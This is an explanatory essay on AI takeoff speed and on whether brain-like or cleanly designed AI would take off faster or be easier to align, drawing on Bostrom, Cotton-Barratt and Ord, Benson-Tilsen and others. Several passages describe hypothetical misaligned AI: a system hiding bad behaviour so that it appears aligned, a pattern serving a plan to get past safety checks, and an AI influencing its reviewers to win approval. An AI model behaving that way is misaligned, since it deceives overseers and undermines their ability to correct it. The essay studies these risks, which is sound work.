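# Human-like and non-human-like AI designs: how they bear on takeoff speed and alignment

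## What takeoff speed and human-like design mean

Engineers might build the first AI system that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work by copying a human brain into software, writing a program that reasons by explicit rules, or training a large network on human text, as the companies behind today's chatbots do. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about which of these designs would improve quickly from human level to far beyond it, and about which of them people could trust to do what they want. These questions are related because the faster a system improves, the less time its developers have to check whether it is safe. Researchers also disagree partly because they use "fast" and "human-like" in several senses, and a claim may be true in only some of them.

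### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a competent human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a similar standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests a system with the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists use on people, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard because, it argues, human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It favours definitions based on how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

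The dispute matters because most accounts time takeoff from the arrival of AGI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said much the same of his company's GPT-6 Astra model. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. A test might not have settled the matter, because scores can depend on the testing software. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) uses a much stricter standard in *Foom & Doom 1*, where an AGI could found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help.

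Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting exercise, defines "far" as twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users, on reflection, want. It concerns the system's goals, which are separate from its abilities. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which leaves open what those goals are. They add that a machine can pursue a goal well without being conscious, as chess programs do.

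### Three ways to measure a takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and the obvious way to measure its speed is by how long it takes. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, call a takeoff fast if it lasts days, weeks or months and slow if it lasts years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the debate's vocabulary, uses three categories. As AI Impacts sets them out, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A six-month takeoff is therefore fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

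Definitions also differ on when takeoff starts and ends. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures it from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point when it could automate 100%. He chose this period because he thought the real disagreement was about the approach to human level. A takeoff in Davidson's sense can therefore end at about the time one in Bostrom's sense begins, so two forecasts of "three years" may describe different periods.

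Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suggested calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. This test doesn't require defining human level. His reasoning is that somewhat weaker AI will come before very powerful AI, and will already be useful enough to have a visible effect on the economy. "Slow" is relative here, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

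Output is an imperfect proxy, though, for how fast AI itself improves. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. Suppose world output is $100 trillion, the AI part is worth $10 billion and grows tenfold every year, and everything else grows at 3% a year. After three years the AI part has reached $10 trillion and the total is about $119 trillion, which is unusual but hardly a transformation. The first year in which total output doubles begins six or seven weeks later, before output has doubled over any four-year period. Christiano's test therefore classes the takeoff as fast, even though the AI part has grown at a steady rate throughout.

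Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for fast takeoff, raised a more drastic objection in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. The two disagreed over whether weaker systems would affect the economy much. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to hold growth near its usual rate until a system powerful enough to bypass them appeared. By then, he thought, economic statistics would no longer matter. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also warns against using economic growth to measure takeoff speed. The test is still useful for the narrower purpose of finding out whether the wider world will get a clear economic warning.

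A third measure is the amount of research needed to cross the gap. Byrnes expects that a new, brain-like kind of AI would need between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, in which the same gap takes millions of person-years. The calendar times are closer, with Byrnes allowing zero to two years and *AI 2027* describing radical change in the world within months, because a takeoff can be short either when little research is needed or when the workforce is enormous. Fifteen researchers would do 30 person-years of work in two years. A million AI workers, each running at ten times human speed, would do a million person-years in about five weeks if the work divided perfectly among them, though in practice it would not.

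### What sets the speed

Bostrom put these two possibilities into one relation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power (O) is the effort put into making a system more intelligent, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance (R) is the effort each further gain in intelligence takes. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) writes the relation as dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, and notes that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three. Invented units are enough to show how the relation behaves.

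In every case, the system's ability starts at 10, effort at 10 and recalcitrance at 5, so the system initially gains 2 units of ability a year. Its later growth depends on how effort and recalcitrance change as it improves.

| Assumption | Start | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and recalcitrance both constant | 10 | 14 | 18 | 30 |
| Effort grows in proportion to ability, recalcitrance constant | 10 | 14.9 | 22.3 | 73.9 |
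| Effort grows in proportion to ability, recalcitrance falls as ability rises (R = 50/I) | 10 | 16.7 | 50 | no finite value |
| Effort and recalcitrance both grow in proportion to ability | 10 | 14 | 18 | 30 |

With constant effort and constant recalcitrance, growth is linear. If the system contributes to its own improvement, so that effort rises with ability, growth becomes exponential, and ability doubles about every three and a half years. If recalcitrance falls as well, growth is faster than exponential, and in this example ability approaches infinity as year five nears. A real machine would reach some physical limit before then, and the formula would no longer apply.

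The last row is Benthall's objection. Easy discoveries tend to come first, so each gain may take more effort than the one before. If that effort rises in step with the system's ability, there is no explosion and growth is linear again. Benthall says Bostrom overlooks this possibility, which is not quite fair, since the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* records Bostrom's view that diminishing returns would eventually set in, for instance for copied brains. But the objection does identify the assumption that the case for an explosion depends on. Benthall also argues that a system cannot improve its predictions without limit by rewriting its own code, because it can never calculate better than perfectly or faster than its hardware permits, and better data has to come from outside. These limits are real, but Benthall does not show that they are anywhere near human level, and limits far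 above it would leave plenty of room for a fast takeoff.

The relation also explains what Bostrom called the crossover, the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mostly from its own work rather than from the work of outsiders. Feedback below the crossover can be very weak. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. A tool that did most of the staff's work would produce much stronger feedback.

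Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low around human level, partly because a machine that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb the internet. One participant in the reading group replied that developers would have used up any such easy gain on the way to human level. This has been true of language models, which learn to predict vast quantities of human text during pretraining, the first stage of their development, long before they can do most human jobs.

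Byrnes uses the same relation to explain his disagreement with researchers who expect language models to reach superintelligence. In his telling, they think recalcitrance is high and rising but expect AI workers to raise optimisation power even faster. He expects a different design with low recalcitrance, which could take off sharply with no increase in effort. Bostrom's relation distinguishes these two claims, which the phrase "fast takeoff" can obscure, but it doesn't show which is correct. Mathematical models of self-accelerating AI research have to replace his symbols with estimates.

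### Why speed matters for safety

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give three reasons to prefer a slow takeoff. First, safety researchers do not yet know what form AGI will take, but in a slow takeoff they could study something close to the real system, which might make their work several times more valuable. Second, concern would spread through society and could bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. Third, competitors would have time to catch up, so the outcome would depend less on a single system having no hidden flaw. They are unsure whether a world of many competing AIs is better overall, and their multipliers are guesses. The basic argument doesn't depend on those numbers, because people learn to handle new technology largely by testing it, watching it fail and correcting it, and each round takes time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*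 makes a similar point about institutions, which would have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error during an intelligence explosion.

The extra time from a slow takeoff helps only if people use it. Yudkowsky cites Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves, yet governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories. He also expects that a moderately capable system would learn to avoid behaviour its operators recognise as bad, and that they would mistake this for good character. If he is right, a misaligned system could appear aligned for years during a slow takeoff.

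Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that people who can influence which kind of AI gets built should push towards slow takeoff. But they think safety researchers should prepare mainly for fast takeoff, because so little other safety work would get done in that case that each additional piece would be more valuable.

### Three meanings of "human-like"

The choice of design may affect takeoff speed, so it matters which of three things people mean by "human-like". In the strict sense, a human-like design gets its abilities from the same inner mechanisms that humans do. Such a system has to learn, form concepts and solve problems the way brains do, but it need not tire, lose its temper or forget things. In a looser sense, people call a system human-like because it learned from human data, such as books, conversations and computer code. Sometimes they mean that it has human drives or values, such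 as curiosity, a desire for company or concern for others' suffering.

An AI trained on human data can work very differently from a human mind. Language models learned from more human writing than any person could read, and they can talk like a person on almost any subject, but Byrnes argues that they acquire their abilities in an unhuman way, by imitating text. His example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, a grammatical language created by children who had grown up without exposure to one. He says a language model trained on no grammatical text would not spontaneously produce grammar.

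An AI can also learn the way a brain does without having human values. Its developers would write its reward function, the part that scores what happens and so shapes what the system comes to want. If that function scores only a factory's output, the brain-like learning method won't make the system compassionate. Human compassion presumably depends on particular machinery in the brain, which the developers would have to understand and deliberately copy. Byrnes says developers could alter a brain-like system's motivation, for example by giving it more intellectual curiosity and less interest in status and gossip. They could just as easily leave out kindness, perhaps without noticing. Conversely, a program that reasons nothing like a brain could in principle pursue a goal that captured human values exactly, if anyone knew how to write such a goal down.

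The main designs differ considerably on the three scales. A clean reasoner is a system of explicit parts that its builders can read, such as a stated goal, a model of the world and a rule of inference. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Brain-inspired AI, which some writers call neuromorphic, uses some of the brain's principles without copying any particular person's brain.

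| Design | Human inner mechanisms | Training on human data | Human drives or values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reasoner with a goal | No | Optional | Only what the builders write into the goal |
| Clean reasoner without goals | No | Optional | None of its own |
| Whole brain emulation | Yes, nearly all | Unnecessary: the copy inherits what the person learned | Yes, the person's own, at least at first |
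| Brain-inspired AI | Some | Varies | Depends on which parts the builders borrow |
| Learning agent built on the brain's algorithm | Yes, for learning | Can learn from people, but not mainly by imitation | Depends on the reward function |
| Language model | Few, on Byrnes's account | Yes, on a vast scale | Disputed: it can express them fluently |

Whole brain emulation is the only design that closely resembles humans in both mechanism and values, and even its values could drift once someone began to edit the copy. Bostrom also ranked designs by how safe he thought they were, but likeness to humans isn't enough to support such a ranking, because a faithful copy of a person's brain would have that person's cruelty and ambition as well as their compassion.

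## Two opposed arguments about which designs take off fast

Two short essays contain opposite predictions about how an AI's inner workings would affect the speed of its takeoff. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that a brain-inspired system might take off slowly because it would be too tangled to rewrite itself. In 2023, the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that a system with the same inner mechanisms as a human mind would take off fast because its developers could easily scale it up.

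### Opacity as a brake

Cotton-Barratt and Ord start from the view, already common among safety researchers, that brain-inspired AI is less safe than the alternatives. The builders of such a system copy much of how the brain works, but they may understand it only well enough to run it on a computer. Alex_Altair and plex give the usual reasons for concern in *Neuromorphic AI*. The system lacks both the faithful copy of human values that a whole brain emulation would have and the theoretical guarantees that a cleaner design might allow.

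Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that a brain-inspired system would be much harder to understand and control, and they say this kind of AI would be bad to have if takeoff is going to be fast. But they add that the AI would face the same difficulty when it tried to improve itself. In Bostrom's terms, this opacity raises the system's recalcitrance. A clean reasoner could look up its own rule of inference, find a slow step and replace it. A brain-inspired system might find only billions of connection strengths, with no labels showing which ones do arithmetic, and would have little idea what to change.

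The full argument has five steps:

1. People would find a brain-inspired AI harder to understand and control than a clean one.
2. The same opacity would make it harder for the AI to carry out fast recursive self-improvement, the loop in which an AI improves AI and the improved AI makes the next improvement.
3. A fast takeoff depends largely on that loop.
4. A brain-inspired AI is therefore less likely to take off fast.
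5. A slow takeoff is so much safer that this may outweigh the loss of control, so perhaps developers should prefer brain-inspired designs.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord hedge their conclusion with "perhaps". Their conclusion depends on the premise that fast takeoff requires self-improvement, which they never state. Byrnes rejects that premise in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he expects a sharp takeoff from brain-like AI even without a self-improvement loop.

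Opacity might also be a problem for designs not based on the brain. Roman Yampolskiy points out in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) that a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. A machine might likewise be too complex to understand itself. Yampolskiy adds that the intelligence needed for self-understanding may grow exponentially with complexity, so a system that fully understands itself at first could lose that ability as it improves. If so, a clean reasoner might start quickly and then slow down, and the difference between the two designs would shrink.

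The legal scholar Peter Salib describes a different way for opacity to slow takeoff. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023), he argues that an improved AI would threaten its unimproved original just as a smarter-than-human AI threatens people. An AI that cared about its goals would therefore have reason not to build a successor whose goals might differ. It might hope to stop just before its values began to drift, but Salib doubts that it could predict the drift unless it had solved interpretability, the problem of working out what a network's inner parts do. A clean reasoner with an explicit goal could copy that goal into its successor and check the copy, while an opaque system would have to risk its successor having different goals.

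Salib's argument applies to fewer cases than its title suggests. Running the same AI on faster chips does little to change its goals, so an AI worried about goal drift could still accept that improvement. The AI also may not get to decide, since its developers could train the successor themselves.

### Preparing for one speed while steering towards another

Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise preparing for a fast takeoff but working towards a slow one. The two parts of this advice are compatible because they apply to different decisions. A researcher choosing a technical problem has almost no effect on takeoff speed, and should ask where an extra year of work would matter most. Someone choosing which kind of AI to fund or build may affect that speed, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it is a mistake for that person to take a fast takeoff as given.

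An invented example shows why the researcher might concentrate on the fast case even if it is unlikely. Suppose people would do 100 researcher-years of safety work before a fast takeoff and 10,000 before a slow one. Suppose also that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so it is as likely to need 100 to 200 researcher-years as 10,000 to 20,000. One extra researcher-year is then about 100 times as likely to determine whether the problem is solved in time in the fast case as in the slow one. Even if the chance of a fast takeoff is only 10%, work aimed at it is worth about eleven times as much as work aimed at a slow one.

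The result depends on that assumption about difficulty. If everyone knew that the problem needed thousands of researcher-years, one more researcher-year would achieve nothing in a fast takeoff. A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay raised this point, and the reply in the comments was that it called for only a modest adjustment, because none of the existing arguments about difficulty was very robust and it was better to consider a wide range of possibilities.

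Cotton-Barratt and Ord also worried that safety researchers who warned about the power of recursive self-improvement might encourage people to build systems that use it. Companies now pursue it openly. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, names several start-ups in the field, including one called Recursive. It is hard to say whether the warnings contributed to this.

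### Benson-Tilsen's dilemma

Benson-Tilsen's argument divides AGIs into those that work internally as people do and those that do not. Benson-Tilsen grants that real systems could fall anywhere in between, and intends the argument for those near one end or the other. A system counts as human-like here only if it shares most of the mechanisms behind human abilities, few of which anyone yet understands explicitly.

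Benson-Tilsen argues that if the system does share those mechanisms, developers could make it far more capable without much difficulty. One reason is that ideas can be combined. A mind holding 1,000 ideas can form 499,500 pairs, and a mind holding 10,000 can form nearly 50 million. If a small, fixed share of pairs leads to something useful, a mind with room for ten times as many ideas has about a hundred times as many useful pairs, even if its style of thinking stays the same. Another reason is that a productive habit of thought may take a mathematician years to develop, but developers could copy it from one digital mind to ten thousand others at once.

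Another reason is feedback. A scientist makes only a few large choices about which research to pursue, and may die before learning whether those choices were right. Later generations learn something from the outcome, but only through books and hearsay. A mind that did not age could see the results of many such choices directly and get better at making them. Benson-Tilsen suspects all this implies a fast takeoff. He expects takeoff to be fast in some senses whatever the design, but thinks the case may be clearest for a human-like one.

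If the system does not share the human mechanisms, the problem is alignment. People would struggle to understand what the system was thinking or trying to do, so they would struggle to predict its effects on the world, let alone choose them.

### Understanding by analogy

That claim rests on a theory of how people understand one another. *Gemini modeling* (Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, 2022) explains the theory by comparing a tree with a woman called Alice. A person works out where a tree will fall by thinking about its weight and shape. Alice usually eats Cheerios for breakfast, but one morning she doesn't go to the cupboard. Then she notices green bananas on the counter, fetches a bowl and takes out the Cheerios. An observer can see at once that Alice thought the Cheerios had run out, then realized from the bananas that someone had been shopping.

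The observer works out what Alice believes by asking, "What would make me act as she did?" This works because the belief that there are Cheerios in the cupboard is almost the same in both heads. In each, it combines with hunger, memory and a habit of drawing conclusions, and leads to the same actions. The observer's idea of the tree's weight is different, because nothing in the tree resembles an idea. Benson-Tilsen calls the way the observer understands Alice "gemini modeling", because the observer has a twin of Alice's belief.

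A matching part is only useful in the right surroundings. A gene affects a mouse embryo because other genes switch it on and off and its protein acts in the body, none of which happens in a laboratory machine that copies DNA. The effects of beliefs and goals also depend on the rest of the mind. Suppose researchers found a pattern inside an unfamiliar AI that became active whenever it dealt with human safety. In a person, such a thought would usually go with a wish to keep people safe, but in the AI it might belong to a plan for getting past safety checks. The researchers couldn't tell which by imagining themselves in the AI's place.

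People are left with only their experience of how the system behaves. This can be quite reliable as long as the system keeps doing the same sort of thing, but Benson-Tilsen expects it to fail when the system applies its abilities in qualitatively new ways. Patterns that people noticed in its behaviour may have held only under the old conditions, and small errors in their understanding of it grow. Conflicts between parts of the system may also intensify and be resolved in a way that nobody had reason to expect.

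Developers might reward an AI for reports that reviewers rate highly. While the AI can only write reports, it will behave much the same whether its goal is to inform reviewers or to please them. Once it can choose the reviewers or influence what they know, the two goals lead to different behaviour, and the developers cannot tell from years of good reports which goal it had. Any system that becomes much more capable will probably go through many changes of this kind.

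Benson-Tilsen allows several exceptions. Familiarity may be enough if the system stays in conditions where people have observed it. People may also be able to predict its behaviour in new conditions if their own minds have the same mechanism and can follow the AI into those conditions. For example, a person who has never been rich can still make a fair guess at how money might change a friend. Some behaviour may be predictable whatever produces it, because proof, law, negotiation or coordination constrains people and machines alike.

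People could also, in principle, come to understand an unfamiliar mechanism explicitly. Benson-Tilsen expects this to be even harder than understanding a human one, because people could study it only from outside. Finally, an AI that nobody could align might still be safe and useful if it gave people new options without pursuing aims of its own. But people would have to use those options, which would strain the system's safety, and a loose collection of capable tools might gradually begin to act strategically.

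The exception for shared mechanisms is weaker than it looks, because Benson-Tilsen also expects a human-like AI to grow far beyond people. Someone who holds 1,000 ideas may not be able to follow a mind that holds a million, even if both think in the same way. Conitzer compares people facing an AI that thinks in fundamentally different concepts to a dog asked whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can have a view about dinner or a walk, but it can't understand this choice, and even after the move it would barely grasp what had happened. A large enough difference in scale might have a similar effect. A human-like design would then be easiest to understand near human level, and in a fast takeoff it would spend very little time at that level.

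### Does improving a system require understanding it?

The opacity argument assumes that an AI has to understand itself to improve itself. In 2008, Yudkowsky argued similarly that human researchers can't make real progress on AI without understanding what they are trying to build. A reader in *SEQ RERUN Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later discussion of his essay, replied that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that outperform other methods even though nobody understands them.

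The reader's point has held up well. Language models are made by a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the output improves, and the engineers who run it cannot say what most of the numbers do. An AI can run the same process. In a single prompt with no real detail, Conitzer asked an AI to train as large a language model from scratch as it could in its computing environment, and it did so without further help. When he asked it to improve the result, it tried and tested a range of changes, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the AI that trained it, so this was not recursive self-improvement. But the AI had built and improved a network without needing to understand its own, and companies can give their systems far more computing power than Conitzer had. The record of language models is further evidence that opaque networks can be improved this way.

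Opacity might still slow the process, because retraining takes longer than editing. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* makes a similar argument. When a language model works inside a program that controls its next step, people or the AI can rewrite the program quickly, but if the whole system is one trained network, each improvement requires training a successor, which takes a lot of computing power and time.

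The effect of this depends on how many rounds are needed. If superintelligence were ten rounds away, takeoff would last two and a half years at three months per round, compared with ten days at one day per round. If two rounds were enough, takeoff would last six months even with the slower method, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call that fast. This version of the argument also depends little on whether a design resembles the brain. It applies to any large trained network, but would not apply to a brain-inspired system that could learn new skills without retraining.

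The delay may also be temporary. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that today's AIs cannot make sense of their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect this to change. An AI might become able to understand and edit its weights, or it might design a more comprehensible AI that could understand itself. In the second case, a brain-inspired system would lead to a clean one. Takeoff would start later, and the developers would be dealing with a clean reasoner designed by an AI they did not fully understand.

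Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. Opacity rules out one method of improvement but not slower ones, so it might lengthen a takeoff from weeks to months or years.

### Does human-like mean scalable?

Benson-Tilsen's argument about speed depends on how easily developers could enlarge a human-like mind. *AI advantages*, a reference page on the website LessWrong, lists several ways they might do this. According to the page, a digital mind could think faster on faster processors and consider more things at once with more memory. It could also copy itself for the cost of the hardware, exchange information faster than people can, and share self-contained skills with other systems.

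Almost all of these advantages come from being software. A clean reasoner could run on a faster chip or make a thousand copies of itself just as a digital brain could, and it might share skills even more easily, since an engineer can separate its parts. So a system doesn't have to be human-like to scale in these ways. This is compatible with Benson-Tilsen's argument, but it weakens the contrast between the two sides of his dilemma, because a non-human-like AI might be both hard to align and quick to take off.

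Human-likeness may still help in one respect, because evolution has already enlarged something like the human design once, whereas engineers don't know whether an untried design will keep improving as they enlarge it. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, and asked what might happen if an AI suddenly acquired a thousand times as much computing power. The comparison is only suggestive, because human brains also differ from chimpanzee brains in organisation, and people owe much of their ability to language and to what earlier generations learned.

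Yudkowsky made the remark during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a more gradual transition. In *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson treated AIs as cheaper and more numerous people and ignored changes to the design of their minds. His own argument was about what would happen when someone made such changes. He added the next day that an AI could expand its brain and redesign its software, and that the gains would rise much more steeply than gains from speed or numbers. Hanson answered that economists already have detailed models of how products improve, and that these could cover parts of minds too. He said the question they were debating was how much improving those parts would raise a mind's productivity.

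Hanson's reply also applies to Benson-Tilsen's argument. A mind with ten times as many ideas has a hundred times as many pairs of ideas to check. Unless it can pick out the promising pairs with little computation, the extra work will roughly cancel the benefit of having more combinations. People seem to have some way of doing this, since they do not test every pair of thoughts. Nobody knows whether it would still work in a mind a thousand times larger. If it did, Benson-Tilsen's conclusion would follow fairly easily. Otherwise, a human-like AI might reach human level and then improve only as fast as its developers could find a better way to search.

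### Could a design be both alien and readable?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's clean architecture is easier to understand because it has explicit parts. Benson-Tilsen expects a system without human mechanisms to be harder to understand because its thoughts have no counterpart in human minds. A system with a clean architecture may fit both descriptions. Benson-Tilsen recognises this possibility and asks what such a system would look like, but does not answer.

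In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, also part of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that intelligence can be understood in principle. Scientists have often been wrong when they declared things beyond explanation, and intelligence has structure and regularities that people have already begun to understand. But Yudkowsky and Soares also think the field is a long way from this understanding, and that many of its present concepts will need refining or replacing. An AI that people could read may therefore be possible, but the developers who reach human level first may not be able to build it.

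The engineer Eric Drexler questions whether a clean design would be alien. He notes that researchers base their model of a rational agent, which holds beliefs and picks the action that best serves its goals, on an idealised picture of a person. People can follow such an agent's reasoning in outline because it resembles their own, even though its mechanism has nothing in common with a brain. Drexler was criticising researchers who assume that any capable AI will resemble an animal or a person. His point also suggests that a clean reasoner would be less strange than a large network that had found its own way of solving problems.

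People can read a system's design and still be unable to predict what it will do. Programmers can inspect every line of a chess program and still lose to it, because they cannot work through the consequences as fast as it does. Conitzer imagines an alien intelligence with no feel for the physics of everyday objects. It could calculate the result of any experiment with them and yet never think of the wheel. People might be in a similar position with an alien AI, even if they had fully documented its design. They could check any step they thought to ask about, but might not realise which possibilities to ask about.

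Opacity and human-likeness are therefore separate properties, and this is why the two arguments do not produce a single ranking of designs.

| Design | What Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument implies | What Benson-Tilsen's argument implies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reasoner | Easier to control, but more likely to take off fast | Hard to align, unless people can understand it explicitly |
| Brain-inspired AI that shares the mechanisms of human ability | Harder to control, but less likely to take off fast | Likely to take off fast, but people can partly understand it by analogy |
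| Brain-inspired AI that borrows only superficial features | Harder to control, but less likely to take off fast | Hard to align |

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument does not distinguish between the two kinds of brain-inspired AI, since people cannot read either, but Benson-Tilsen's puts them on opposite sides of the dilemma. If a developer copied the way neurons connect but missed whatever makes human thought effective, people could not understand the resulting system by reading it or by analogy with human thought.

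### Weighing speed against control

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik compares brain-inspired AI with what he calls mathematical AI, which is roughly the clean kind. He thinks mathematical AI would have more transparent goals and could preserve them more easily. Like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, he also thinks it is more prone to sudden breakthroughs. Like Benson-Tilsen, he expects people to predict a mind more easily when its psychology resembles their own. He concludes that mathematical AI has a better best case but a worse worst case. Someone who mainly wants to avoid terrible outcomes could therefore accept every fact that supporters of clean designs rely on and still prefer brain-inspired AI.

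Experts also disagree about which kind of AI is safer. Tomasik reports that participants in a 2011 workshop ranked brain-inspired AI as more controllable than mathematical AI, unless the mathematical AI had been designed to be friendly. The workshop's combined estimate of the chance of a good outcome was 14% both for mathematical AI and for brain emulation or brain-inspired AI. Bostrom, by contrast, considers mathematical AI safer than brain-inspired AI.

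A small calculation shows how the ranking can turn on modest differences of opinion. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any study. The total risk of a design is

total risk = (chance of fast takeoff × risk if fast) + (chance of slow takeoff × risk if slow)

Suppose a clean design has a 0.5 chance of a fast takeoff, with a 0.4 chance of catastrophe if takeoff is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. Its total risk of catastrophe is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Suppose a brain-inspired design has only a 0.2 chance of a fast takeoff but is harder to control, so its chance of catastrophe is 0.6 if takeoff is fast and 0.15 if it is slow. Its total risk is 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24.

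The clean design is safer at either speed, but the brain-inspired one has the lower total risk because it is more likely to take off slowly. These numbers illustrate Cotton-Barratt and Ord's point. Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would compare 0.4 with 0.6 and choose the clean design without noticing that the choice also affects the speed.

| Assumptions | Clean design | Brain-inspired design | Lower risk |
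|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.25 | 0.24 | Brain-inspired |
| Brain-inspired risk in a slow takeoff is 0.2 instead of 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.28 | Clean |
| Brain-inspired chance of fast takeoff is 0.8 instead of 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.51 | Clean |
| As in the row above, and clean risk is 0.6 at either speed | 0.60 | 0.51 | Brain-inspired |

The brain-inspired design loses its advantage if its risk in a slow takeoff rises from 0.15 to just over 0.16, or its chance of a fast takeoff from 0.2 to just over 0.22. Nobody can estimate either number that precisely. Benson-Tilsen's argument suggests a much larger increase in the chance of a fast takeoff, at least for a system that shares the mechanisms of human ability. If that chance is 0.8, the system's total risk is 0.51, about twice that of the clean design.

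But it would be inconsistent to accept his view of speed and ignore his view of alignment. If people cannot understand a mind unlike their own, the original risk estimates for the clean design are too low. Raising them to 0.6 at both speeds gives a total of 0.60, and the brain-inspired design again has the lower total risk. The clean design's risk stays low only if its builders can understand it, and still understand it after it has begun to rewrite itself.

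## A clean reasoner that rewrites its own code

Many early writers on fast takeoff pictured a clean reasoner that could read and edit its own source code. It has a goal that scores possible futures, a world model that predicts the result of each action, and a planner that searches for the action with the best predicted score. Suppose it schedules parcel deliveries and notices that its planner spends 80% of its time recalculating distances it has already worked out. It adds a table to store them, which makes the planner run five times as fast, and it can use the saved time to look for the next improvement.

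The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is one of those activities. Those machines could then design even better ones. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) expects deliberately designed programs to be easier to improve in this way than brains, which he compares to undocumented spaghetti code.

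### The ideal agent in one formula

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter worked out what a perfect reasoner would do if computation cost nothing. His ideal agent, AIXI, deals with its environment in steps. At each step it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. At step k, if the last step is m, it chooses its action like this:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q: U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

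The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2^(−ℓ(q)) | The weight of a program q, which halves with each extra bit of its length ℓ(q) |
| Σ(q: U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) | Add up the weights of all programs that, when a universal computer U runs them on these actions, output exactly these observations and rewards |
| [rₖ + … + rₘ] | The total reward from now until the last step |
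| Σ(oₘrₘ) | Add up over everything the environment might send back at that step |
| max(aₘ) | Assume AIXI will take the best action at each later step |
| argmax(aₖ) | Take the action now that gives the highest total |

Each program q is a hypothesis about how the environment works. AIXI starts with all possible programs and drops those that contradict what it observes, so learning and planning are parts of one calculation. Suppose a 10-bit program predicts that pressing the left button always gives a reward, and a 20-bit program predicts that it does so until step 1,000 and then stops. Both fit everything AIXI has seen by step 500, but the shorter one has 1,024 (2¹⁰) times the weight, so AIXI keeps pressing the left button.

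No computer can carry out this calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and the only general way to find out what one outputs is to run it. Some programs never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always identify them in advance. Hutter also described a limited version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Even with a length limit of 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, there are roughly 10³⁰ programs to try. A computer that tested a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action.

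AIXI also cannot improve itself. The formula treats the agent as outside its environment, and none of the agent's actions can change the formula.

### Rewriting only after a proof

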